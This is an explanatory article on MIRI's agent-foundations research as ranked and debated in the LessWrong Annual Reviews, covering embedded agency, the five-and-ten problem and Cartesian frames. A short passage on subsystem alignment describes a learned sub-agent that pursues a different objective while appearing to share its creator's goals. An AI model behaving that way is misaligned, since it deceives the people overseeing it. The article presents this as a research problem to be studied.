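# Agent foundations and MIRI research in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

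## How the Annual Review works and what agent foundations is

In the LessWrong Annual Review, users of LessWrong, an online forum mostly about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, write assessments of posts one to two years old and vote to rank them. The Review has taken place every winter since 2019, and work on agent foundations has figured in it from the beginning. Researchers in agent foundations try to develop a mathematical and conceptual account of what agents are and how they reason, as groundwork for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Most of this research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. "Embedded Agents", by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, took first place in the first Review.

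Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, not the year of the vote. Users voted in the 2018 Review in January 2020, and the results of the latest Review, for 2024, came out in February 2026.

### From nomination to the "Best of LessWrong"

LessWrong already has upvotes, which add up to a score called karma for each post and each user, but the organisers wanted a slower form of judgement. In the discussion under Ben Pace (2020), *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, one of them explained that upvotes favour exciting posts and comment counts favour controversial ones, while a vote held a year later makes people compare posts with one another. LessWrong's own overview likens the Review to peer review. RobertM, a member of the site's team, argued in *The 2024 LessWrong Review* (2025) that mathematicians can check their ideas with proofs and physicists with experiments, but most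 of what LessWrong's users argue about allows neither, so they need some other way to find out whether last year's enthusiasm was misplaced.

The process has three stages, and the figures in Pace (2024), *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, show how much each one filters out. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022. In the first stage, which lasts about two weeks, they cast preliminary votes, and 579 posts received at least one. The 363 posts with two or more went on to a month of discussion. There, users write reviews, which are comments that assess a post in hindsight. Only posts with at least one review reach the final vote, which runs for another two weeks, and in that year 168 did. (The first Review had no preliminary vote. Users nominated posts in comments, and two nominations were enough.)

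Organisers have asked reviewers to do more than praise or criticise posts. Pace (2019), in *The Review Phase*, suggested asking what a post added to the conversation and whether its reasoning was sound. In instructions to reviewers, RobertM asked for details such as how a post changed the reviewer's plans or what misunderstanding it caused. Voters see the reviews beside the posts as they vote. One user pointed out that a post's first review admits it to the final vote, so critics of a weak post have an incentive to wait until someone who likes it has reviewed it.

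Prizes and publication follow the vote. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, Raemon (2019), another of the organisers, announced $2,000 for the top three to five posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviewers. The 2020 Review had a $10,000 prize fund for authors, plus up to $5,000 to match users' donations. The first three Reviews also led to printed books, which the editors filled by going down the ranking and skipping posts that did not suit print. Since 2024 the top 50 posts of every Review have instead had a permanent place on the site, in a collection now called "Best of LessWrong". *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced the collection with six categories, including separate ones for "AI Strategy" and "Technical AI Safety". The moderators treat the vote as strong advice but reserve some editorial judgement.

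### What a vote costs

Each voter has 500 points to use on votes for or against posts. The first vote on a post uses one point, the second uses two more, the third three more, and so on, so a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. Negative votes use as many points as positive ones.

| Strength of vote on one post | Cost in points | Number of posts that 500 points will cover at this strength |
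|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 |
| 10 | 55 | 9 |

This is called quadratic voting because the cost of a vote grows roughly with the square of its strength. Pace (2019) explains in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* that if every vote cost the same, a voter who wanted the most influence would put all their votes on one favourite. When each extra vote for the same post costs more, another vote for the favourite soon costs more than a first vote for a different post, so the voter spreads their votes across posts. In theory, voters keep buying votes for a post until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so their votes show how much they value each post as well as how they rank them.

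Jameson Quinn, a LessWrong author who writes about voting theory, was sceptical of quadratic voting. Quinn argued that the mathematical case for it assumes people vote strategically as individuals, but strategic voters tend to act in factions, against which the method has no special protection. Quinn conceded that a small, nerdy and fairly harmonious forum was close to the ideal place to try it. Another commenter worried that if a post was certain to get into the book, its admirers would gain nothing from giving it more votes and would use their points on other posts. The commenter's example was the MIRI work on embedded agency, which won anyway.

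In the first Review, most voters sorted posts into five groups, from "No" to "Crucial", and the site's software converted the groups into votes, which they could then adjust. Recent ballots offer vote strengths of 1, 4 and 9, which roughly mean "good", "important" and "extremely important", and the software scales down any ballot that exceeds 500 points.

Voters can concentrate their budget on a single post, up to a vote of strength 31. One voter in the first Review came close, using 465 points to cast a vote of −30 against Richard Ngo's "Realism about rationality".

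### Who votes, and how precise a place is

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the 2018 Review. According to Pace (2020), *2018 Review: Voting Results!*, 59 of the 430 eligible people voted on 75 posts, and the median post received votes from 17 people. With so few voters, Pace calculated, changing a post's score by 10 to 15 points was enough to move it about ten positions. Two or three people with moderately strong opinions could do that, as could one person with a very strong opinion. By the same arithmetic, the vote of −30 could have lowered Ngo's post by some twenty places. Pace trusted the order to within about ten places, though he thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. First place in that Review is therefore reasonably reliable, but the difference between 20th and 28th is noise.

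The organisers also made mistakes, which they published. For the first half of the voting period, every voter saw the posts in the same order, starting with those that had the fewest nominations, and 15 to 30 per cent more people voted on the posts near the top of the page. A programming error gave every negative vote one free unit of strength; correcting it moved a few posts by one position and fewer by two or three. The team discarded one ballot because it had used 10,000 points. Pace judged the effect of these problems to be small compared with the ordinary noise of a small vote.

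Many voters also wasted part of their influence. The ranking depends only on the differences between a voter's votes, so lowering every vote by one doesn't change it. Someone who gives 20 posts out of 50 a strength of 5 uses 300 points. Giving those 20 a strength of 4 and the other 30 a strength of −1 has the same effect on the order and uses 230. Few people voted this way, and those who did had more influence.

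Before the first vote, Pace wrote that many users could not personally tell which alignment posts were good. He was content to let them rely on people they trusted, and named Demski, one of the winning authors, among those he relied on himself. A technical post's high rank can therefore reflect its author's reputation as well as voters' own understanding of the work, and the vote totals do not separate the two. The organisers have also separately counted the votes of members of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers. In the 2018 Review, that count moved one technical post, "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", into the top ten.

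The organisers later opened the vote to more people and then gave established users more weight. In the second and third Reviews, they published the ranking by users with at least 1,000 karma and looked at the wider vote alongside it. The choice of electorate could decide the winner. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (Raemon, 2022) and the discussion below it show that voters as a whole put a Covid risk calculator first by a wide margin, while high-karma users preferred a draft report forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. The rest of the top ten barely differed between the two rankings.

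After that the organisers combined the two groups, counting the votes of high-karma users three times. *Vote in the LessWrong review!* (habryka, 2024) opened the 2022 Review's ballot to everyone who had registered before 2021. Of the 333 people who voted, 121 had at least 1,000 karma, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. Counted three times, their votes make up about four fifths of the total, ignoring how strong each vote was. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025) replaced the threshold with a sliding scale that rises with karma. Most long-standing users' votes now count eight or nine times as much as a newcomer's, and a few users' votes count 14 times as much. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) kept that scale for 363 voters.

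All this makes it risky to compare ranks across years. Tenth place in the 2018 Review meant tenth of 75 posts in a vote by 59 veterans. In the 2022 Review it meant tenth of 168 in a weighted vote by 333 people, after a year in which users had published about three times as many posts. A research programme could fall in the ranking even if nobody's opinion of it changed, because more good posts on other subjects had appeared. The published lists for the 2022 and 2023 Reviews also start numbering at 0, so the post marked 9 came tenth.

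### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also started LessWrong, founded MIRI, which did much to establish AI alignment as a subject. Its research has been unusually mathematical. While other groups experiment on existing AI systems, agent foundations researchers start with idealised models of rational agents from economics, statistics and computer science, look for places where those models fail, and try to fix them. They hope that understanding what sound reasoning and stable goals mean in a machine will help people build a powerful one that stays safe, or at least foresee how it might fail.

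The usual example of such a model is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, AIXI works through the following steps:

1. It takes every computer program that could be generating the environment's responses and discards those that disagree with the history so far.
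2. It gives each remaining program of length *L* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so that simple explanations count for more than complicated ones.
3. It works out the expected total reward of each possible course of action under that weighting, up to some horizon.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again.

No computer could carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. The definition is still complete, since it covers learning and planning in any environment that a program can generate.

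The definition depends on a sharp line between agent and environment, across which the agent sends only actions and receives only observations and rewards. Researchers call this line a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. A person playing a video game is in roughly this position, since the player can lose the game but nothing in it can directly alter the player's brain.

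A real machine has no such protection, and MIRI's researchers think AIXI fails here. A robot's computer is part of the world the robot reasons about. Someone can unplug it, and the robot can damage its own processor or rewrite its own program. AIXI has no proper way to represent any of this, because its own workings lie outside every world it considers. AIXI can also consider every candidate world at once, but a real machine is only a small part of the world and cannot store a complete model of it, least of all one that includes the machine and the model itself.

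Even the notion of choice becomes unclear. When a boundary separates the agent from its environment, we can find out what a different action would do by putting it into the environment and seeing what comes out. Without the boundary, the agent is a physical object running a particular program, which will produce one particular action in given circumstances. Asking what would follow from another action then means asking what the world would be like if that program gave an output it does not in fact give, and researchers have no agreed method for answering that. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and made of the same stuff, is called an embedded agent.

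The Reviews can cover only the part of this research that is public. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal by default, publishing only when it had a specific reason to.

The Reviews also mix agent foundations with the many essays that MIRI's staff, especially Yudkowsky, have written on how dangerous AI is and what people should do about it. The top two posts in the 2022 Review were both Yudkowsky's: "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect catastrophe, and "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Neither contains a theorem or proposes a formal model of an agent. Readers can agree with the forecast in these essays whether or not they think the mathematics of embedded agents is promising, so votes for the essays are poor evidence about agent foundations. A few posts are hard to classify. "The Rocket Alignment Problem",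 which came second in the 2018 Review, argues that MIRI's kind of basic research is necessary but contains none of that research. It is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky about people trying to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out the physics of orbits.

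## The 2018 Review: "Embedded Agents" and the dispute over a theory of rationality

"Embedded Agents" is the first post in an illustrated series that its authors later turned into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper compares two characters. Alexei, who plays a video game, represents AIXI and other agents behind a Cartesian boundary. Emmy is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide the open questions about her into four problems and warn that these overlap.

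### Four problems for an embedded agent

Decision theory covers the problem of how to choose without a Cartesian boundary. Most optimisation methods take a function from actions to scores and pick the highest-scoring action, but Emmy has no such function. Her world is bigger than she is, so it may also contain copies of her. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one should decide as though it were controlling both.

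The problem of embedded world-models also comes from Emmy's size. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. Many guarantees that it will learn the truth assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Emmy is too small to store the true hypothesis, so her probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated. Her model is also part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. The map will be wrong however much the mapmaker knows.

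Robust delegation is the problem of entrusting one's goals to something smarter. Emmy may improve herself or build a more intelligent successor, and she wants the result to keep pursuing her goals. She decides what to build, so she has all the power at first, but afterwards the successor can outthink her. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for a formal reasoner to trust a more powerful one consistently. Even a well-meaning successor has the problem of working out the goals of a creature that is, from its point of view, "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology".

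The last problem, subsystem alignment, concerns Emmy's own parts. Suppose she gives the job of making money to a sub-agent that wants nothing else. It may suggest plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more. She could also create such a sub-agent by accident. If she searches a large enough set of programs for one that does a job well, she may find one that runs its own search for ways to achieve a slightly different objective from hers. That program would have a reason to appear to share her goals.

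### The five-and-ten problem

The paper's most detailed example comes from decision theory. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten, but Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that can prove things about its own behaviour may always take the five.

Their agent is a short program that has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The ten is worth more, but the agent might still find a proof of this statement, *P*: "If the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if the agent takes the ten it gets $0."

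1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time the agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent took the five and got $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent did not take the ten.
4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can follow steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove this too.
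5. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. The agent therefore proves *P* and takes the five.

The agent's logic has no mistake, and thinking for longer won't help, because the proof leads the agent to take the action that makes its conclusion true. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the agent won't take the ten, so it is no reason to avoid the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem, because once it is certain that it won't take the ten, calculating what it would get by taking it requires dividing zero by zero.

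The authors admit that they cheated slightly by making their program take the ten by default, so that only a proof can make it take the five. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and acts on whatever it learns about the two bills, does take the ten, because the sensible proof is very short in such a simple world. Replacing the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the spurious proof the shortest.

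Making the agent unsure of its own action often fails as well. An agent that nearly always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects disaster from turning right, so it keeps turning left. A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what happens. But the results of a random action can differ from those of a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an agent that was consistently willing to steal.

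People have no trouble taking the ten, even if they can only imagine taking the five by supposing that they had gone blind. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it shows that we can't say exactly what it means to compare an action with its alternatives, even when we know everything about the situation, not because they worry that future machines will get this choice wrong. Critics can accept this and still doubt that anyone needs an exact answer to build safe AI. Much of the argument in the 2018 Review was about whether such an answer is needed.

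### What voters and reviewers liked

"Embedded Agents" came first in the vote, and Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" came second. Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", which MIRI's *Embedded Agency* reading list places under embedded world-models, came sixth. The vote was too noisy for that exact rank to mean much. Only 20 of the 75 posts were about AI, according to *2018 Review*, but AI posts took four of the first six places.

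Another of Demski's posts, "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", was the only post in the review to get no negative votes. It is a hand-drawn account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements so that no one can manipulate those probabilities by choosing which proofs to reveal. The lack of negative votes may be partly due to abstention, since people who can't follow a technical post have little reason to vote against it.

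In nominations and reviews, people mostly thanked Demski and Garrabrant for their explanations. One called "Embedded Agents" the friendliest account of MIRI's research agenda then available, and another felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time. One reviewer had never before read anything on AI alignment that seemed to ask the right questions, and liked the ambition to understand agents as well as we understand refrigerators. The post surveys unsolved problems, and nobody praised it for solving one. A voter could rank it first while doubting that MIRI would ever solve them. Similarly, one admirer of "The Rocket Alignment Problem" was sceptical of MIRI's approach but thought the dialogue a solid introduction to the intuitions behind it.

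When a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency covers, Garrabrant declined to give a figure. He said the series repackages problems MIRI already had, turning a list of things people wished they understood about aligning AI into parts of one mystery about the world. He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, in which researchers start with a plan for safe AI and try to find and fix its flaws. His own group, he said, tries to build up understanding until the problem looks easier.

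Garrabrant illustrated the difference with a story told by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. The two had discussed a puzzle about getting simple robots to explore a maze. Hubinger kept proposing solutions and looking for counterexamples, while Garrabrant tended to prove everything he could about the robots until he had a solution. Garrabrant thought this kind of research was more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off, and more likely to survive big changes in the field.

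### Momentum or fitness?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had published "Realism about rationality" in September 2018 to explain why he was sceptical of agent foundations. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with a precise equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't treat this way even though their subject makes no sense without it. An organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings, and no simple formula connects it to more basic traits.

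Ngo defined realism about rationality as the mindset of expecting intelligence to be more like momentum than like fitness. Someone with this mindset finds it natural that an ideal decision theory exists, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they do no visible harm. Ngo thought the evidence was against this, because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is messy. He meant the essay to describe his view more than to justify it.

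One nominator valued the post for naming a common disagreement with MIRI, which saved people from repeating the same endless debate. Demski called it a straw man in his review. He thought MIRI's position was closer to "rationality is like fitness", and that little depended on the answer. Biologists can't write down a fitness function, but they still need the theory of evolution, and Demski wanted the equivalent theory for agents. He suspected that the post had made the discussion worse. One commenter wondered whether the post's −30 vote was an ordinary "No" that the software had inflated. The organisers replied that a "No" could have become −6 at most, so the voter must have intended a strong vote.

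Ngo replied to Demski's review by restating his own claim that some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not when pushed to an extreme. We can say that one animal is fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" means nothing, and he suspected the same of "perfect rationality". He thought MIRI was studying intelligence mostly at that extreme. He later added a note to the essay recommending this reply as the better summary of his position.

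Demski partly agreed, but answered that agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. His example was logical induction, a MIRI method meant to let reasoners with limited computing power assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ngo doubted that researchers could get far if the ideal they started from was incoherent. Demski thought probability theory had already proved a useful starting point, both for statisticians and in everyday reasoning. This exchange gets closer to the real disagreement than the essay did. The five-and-ten problem could support either side, since it shows an idealised reasoner failing and is also an example of MIRI's researchers studying such a failure.

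Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the essay from the opposite position, since she did expect a simple theory of rationality. Her review explained why some sciences are cleaner than others. Fundamental physics has short laws and precise concepts, and subjects get messier from there through biology to economics. At each step, she argued, scientists study something more particular, and their theories have to include the information that picks it out. For example, a general theory of planets is simpler than a detailed description of the Earth. Mathematics is still useful in the messier subjects, but the models are less accurate or have more quantities to measure.

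In an earlier debate with Ngo, which her review endorsed, Kosoy ranked rationality as more basic than even physics, because it explains how to arrive at a correct theory of physics. She also argued that a general theory of minds can leave out the accidents of hardware and history that fill any particular mind. Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game. That is a good answer to her point about physics, but it doesn't address her argument about leaving out accidents. The larger difficulty for Kosoy is that whoever builds a powerful AI will build a particular one, accidents included. She compared the theory she had in mind to complexity theory, which sorts computing problems by how quickly the work grows with their size. Programmers can't get the best algorithm from complexity theory, but they can learn which goals to give up,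 and cryptographers can learn what guarantees to expect.

### Whether a theory would help

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who shared many of Ngo's doubts, also had a post in the top 15, "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". Coherence arguments are meant to show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so these arguments alone can't show that an advanced AI will pursue goals. Daniel Filan, then one of the most active reviewers, accepted the proof but thought the title went a little too far, because some coherence arguments rule out behaviour such as handing over unlimited money for nothing, and that implies a degree of goal-direction. Shah stood by the post in the Review and regretted that the community still didn't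 seem to believe it.

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Shah listed three things he thought MIRI's researchers must believe if they expected their work to reduce the risk from AI.

| Condition | Shah's view | Demski's view |
|---|---|---|
| People can learn more about ideal rational agents than they know now | Agrees | Agrees |
| This will help them build AI systems that they understand better | Partly agrees | Broadly agrees |
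| They will learn it in time to affect real AI systems | Disagrees | Pessimistic, but works as if it were true |

On the third condition, Demski answered that building safe AI without such an understanding looked even less likely, so he might as well pursue it in case it came in time. He also thought he was best suited to that kind of work. His case for agent foundations therefore depends heavily on his pessimism about other approaches. Someone who thinks ordinary machine-learning research has a fair chance of making AI safe could share all his beliefs about rationality and still work on something else.

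Shah then decided that the main disagreement was about the second condition. Engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't have to think about the machine code underneath, because the addition almost always works. Shah argued that only very precise theories can support many layers, and that a rough theory is useful only for things directly above it. A theory from MIRI would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe advanced AI, and he thought that was one layer too many. He guessed that no theory of rationality could be precise enough, and supposed Demski would guess that one could. Demski agreed that this was where they differed.

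Demski's partial reply was that computer security experts don't need an exact model of every attacker. They look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system someone actually builds, and that MIRI's theories were too far from real systems for anyone to be confident in such assumptions. Filan said that theories of management and liberal government have helped people build better companies and states despite being imprecise. Shah considered companies and states to be only one layer above the theory.

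*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, distinguishes the two critics' positions. Ngo doubted that a mathematical theory of rationality existed, and Shah doubted that finding one would help much with alignment. Filan concluded in his review that Ngo's essay was not fit for purpose, partly because he, Shah and Demski had argued at length while using "realism" in different senses. If rationality was not "real", Shah expected a theory of it to be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, while Demski expected something more like evolutionary biology. The organisers seem to have thought the argument worthwhile, since they gave Kosoy $300 for her reviews of this and two other posts, and Ngo and Shah $50 each for their part in the discussion.

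### Ngo changes his mind

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argued that the field studies something real by almost entirely mathematical means, and that it was hard even to think of an experiment that would help. In a long reply, a critic quoted a 2018 comment by Ngo, who had granted that searching for simple laws worked well for the motion of the planets, but added that sociologists trying to find out what makes people happy would do better with experiments than with elegant equations.

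In September or October 2025, Ngo wrote under that criticism that his position had changed dramatically. He would "now basically endorse something very close to what I was calling 'rationality realism'", though he would have to reread the essay to say how close. He also thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, which reverses his own example. He didn't argue for the change in the comment, which bears more on whether a theory of rationality exists than on Shah's question of whether one would help in time. When someone asked for an explanation, Ngo linked to two pieces. One recasts the usual distinction between alignment and capabilities research as one between science and engineering, the terms Garrabrant had used.

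## The 2019 and 2020 Reviews: Cartesian frames and the critique of utility functions

MIRI's researchers did well again in the 2019 Review, in which 88 people voted on 116 posts. The rankings given here, from *2019 Review*, count only the votes of the 61 people with at least 1,000 karma. "Risks from Learned Optimization", whose five authors included Garrabrant, came second. It develops a concern from the embedded agency series about sub-agents with their own goals. Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts influence the events they describe, came third. His "Selection vs Control", which came 11th, distinguishes optimisers that can compare many options before picking one, such as search algorithms, from those that get a single attempt, such as guided missiles. Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", a defence of the idea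 that a rational agent has a utility function, appears in *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, the file in LessWrong's code that lists the posts in "Best of LessWrong". The organisers used the vote to choose essays for a second set of books, *The Engines of Cognition*.

"Thoughts on Human Models", which Garrabrant co-wrote, argues that AI systems might be safer if they did not model people. It finished far down the list. In the discussion after the vote, one of his colleagues said it was among the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for AI safety. The colleague had not reviewed it, partly because it seemed uncouth to write a review that only said the post deserved votes. Garrabrant said the result didn't surprise him, since nearly every concrete plan for safe AI relies on modelling humans and the post offers no alternative. He now thought his real reason for the argument was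 that safe reasoning about people is very hard to separate from dangerous reasoning about people, while developers might be able to check that a system is thinking only about, say, better transistors. Another commenter doubted that the risks from human models were comparable to those of failing at alignment altogether.

### What a Cartesian frame is

In October 2020 Garrabrant began publishing a sequence of posts on Cartesian frames, and the first, "Introduction to Cartesian Frames", entered the 2020 Review. The embedded agency series had argued that no sharp line separates a real agent from its environment. Garrabrant now proposed to keep drawing such lines but to treat each as one of many ways of dividing up the same world. For example, we can treat a football team as an agent whose environment is the pitch and the opposing team, or we can treat one player as the agent and include the teammates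 in the environment.

In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk on the sequence, Garrabrant (2020) defines a frame over a set of possible worlds *W* as a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options and *E* is the set of the environment's. The dot is a function that gives the world *a* · *e* that results if the agent chooses *a* and the environment turns out to be *e*. A small frame fits in a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. In Garrabrant's example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or stays sunny.

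| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry no umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Nothing in the definition mentions actions, sensors or time. Garrabrant recovers versions of them from the pattern of worlds in the table. He treats a property of the world as a set *S* of possible worlds, namely those in which the property holds, and defines four things an agent may be able to do with it:

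- It can ensure *S* if at least one row contains only worlds in *S*. By choosing that row the agent gets *S* whatever the environment does.
- It can prevent *S* if at least one row contains no worlds in *S*.
- It can control *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe *S* if, for any two options *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>, it also has an option that gives the same result as *a*<sub>0</sub> whenever the resulting world is in *S*, and the same result as *a*<sub>1</sub> whenever it is not.

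The agent in the table controls whether it carries an umbrella, since the first row ensures that it does and the second ensures that it doesn't. It can't control the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

The agent can't observe the rain either. To do so, it would need an option for every policy of the form "if it rains do this, otherwise do that". One such policy is "carry an umbrella if it rains, otherwise don't", which would put the umbrella in the rain column and no umbrella in the sun column. Neither row has that combination. If the agent can look outside before leaving home, Garrabrant represents this by adding two rows.

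| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Now, for any two rows, the table contains a row with the rain entry from the first and the sun entry from the second, so rain has become observable. The agent also now controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

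Adding only the sensible new row, "carry one only if it rains", would not have been enough. The definition requires every conditional policy, including the perverse one of carrying an umbrella only in the sun. Without that policy, the agent doesn't observe rain at all by this definition. In his summary of the sequence for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah remarked on how black-and-white this criterion is.

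The frame also doesn't mark any options as basic. Most people would treat "always" and "never" as the simple choices and the other two as policies built from them. Garrabrant points out that we could just as well start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite" and build "always" and "never" from those, which gives the same table.

### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

If there is at least one possible environment, no property can be both observable and controllable. The proof is short:

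1. Suppose that an agent can both control and observe *S*, and pick any environment *e*.
2. The agent can prevent *S*, so it has an option *a*<sub>0</sub> that leads to a world outside *S* in *e*. It can also ensure *S*, so it has an option *a*<sub>1</sub> that leads to a world inside *S*.
3. Because it can observe *S*, it must have an option that copies *a*<sub>0</sub> if the result is in *S* and copies *a*<sub>1</sub> if it isn't.
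4. In *e*, if the result of this option is in *S*, it must equal the result of *a*<sub>0</sub>, which is outside *S*. If the result is outside *S*, it must equal the result of *a*<sub>1</sub>, which is inside. Both are contradictions, so the option can't exist.

For the umbrella, the impossible policy is "if I am carrying an umbrella, don't carry one, and if I'm not, carry one". Shah compared it to the sentence "this sentence is false". The same argument shows that an agent can observe a property only if the environment fully determines it, so that each column lies wholly inside *S* or wholly outside it. That condition isn't sufficient. In the first table, the environment fully determines whether it rains, but the agent still can't observe it. An agent can both observe and ensure a property only if the property holds in every world in the table.

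Under these definitions, an agent with only one option can observe everything, because it trivially carries out every conditional policy, while an agent that picks the world alone can observe nothing. Garrabrant admits that people might instead call the first agent blind and the second all-knowing, but he uses "observe" to mean only being able to make one's choice depend on something. Another of his examples adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because no row can prevent the meteor. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor, and it even counts as observing whether the meteor strikes.

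Garrabrant saw a hint of time in the distinction between observing and controlling, since whatever an agent can observe must in some sense come before whatever it controls. Shah used chess to explain how the sequence develops this idea. Suppose Alice's options are complete strategies for playing White. Bob's first move is not observable in this frame, because Alice's own first move can't depend on it. But we can treat her first move as part of the environment, which Garrabrant calls externalising. Bob's first move is then observable for the remaining part of Alice. Repeating this for each move gives a series of frames in which Alice controls less and less and observes more and more, so the sequence derives something like the passage of time from frames that don't include time explicitly.

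### Agents inside agents

An agent that is part of another agent is hard to represent in game theory or the AIXI model. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents the theory of Cartesian frames to philosophers, uses a corporation as its example. A personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole company, but not of the finance department.

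The theory compares agents using morphisms, which translate between frames. Let *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A morphism from *C* to *D* consists of a function *g* from *A* to *B* and a function *h* from *F* to *E*, such that *a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* and *f*. Each of the first agent's options thus has an equivalent among the second's, and both frames give the same world. If there is a morphism from *C* to *D*, *D*'s agent is at least as strong as *C*'s. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a scenic coast road, which is slow in the rain, or a dependable highway, and then discovers a third road that is both fast and pretty. There is a morphism from her old situation to her new one, but not in the other direction, because none of her old options was as reliably good as the new road.

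A subagent, roughly, plays a game in which the outcome is another agent's choice. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a button, and a light comes on if either of them presses. As a team they control the light completely. Alice alone can ensure that it comes on, but she can't prevent it, because Bob might press. Her choice and Bob's together determine whether the team turns the light on or leaves it off, so Alice is a subagent of the team. But we can't rebuild the team from the separate frames for Alice and Bob. Each frame shows only that somebody else can turn the light on, and that could be a third person. If we also specified who pressed in each possible world, the ambiguity would disappear. Whether one agent counts as part of another therefore depends on how finely we describe the world.

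The same definition covers an agent at different times. Someone who decides to eat out but hasn't chosen a restaurant has kept some rows of the table and crossed out the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the person after this commitment as a subagent of the person before it.

### How readers received the frames

Shah liked the sequence. He wrote that people in AI safety had discussed for years where to draw the line around an agent, and that nobody had formalised the question this well. He tests foundational theories by asking whether someone can explain their main results without difficult notation. The sequence mostly passed, because he could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems despite having skipped most of the proofs. He left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive.

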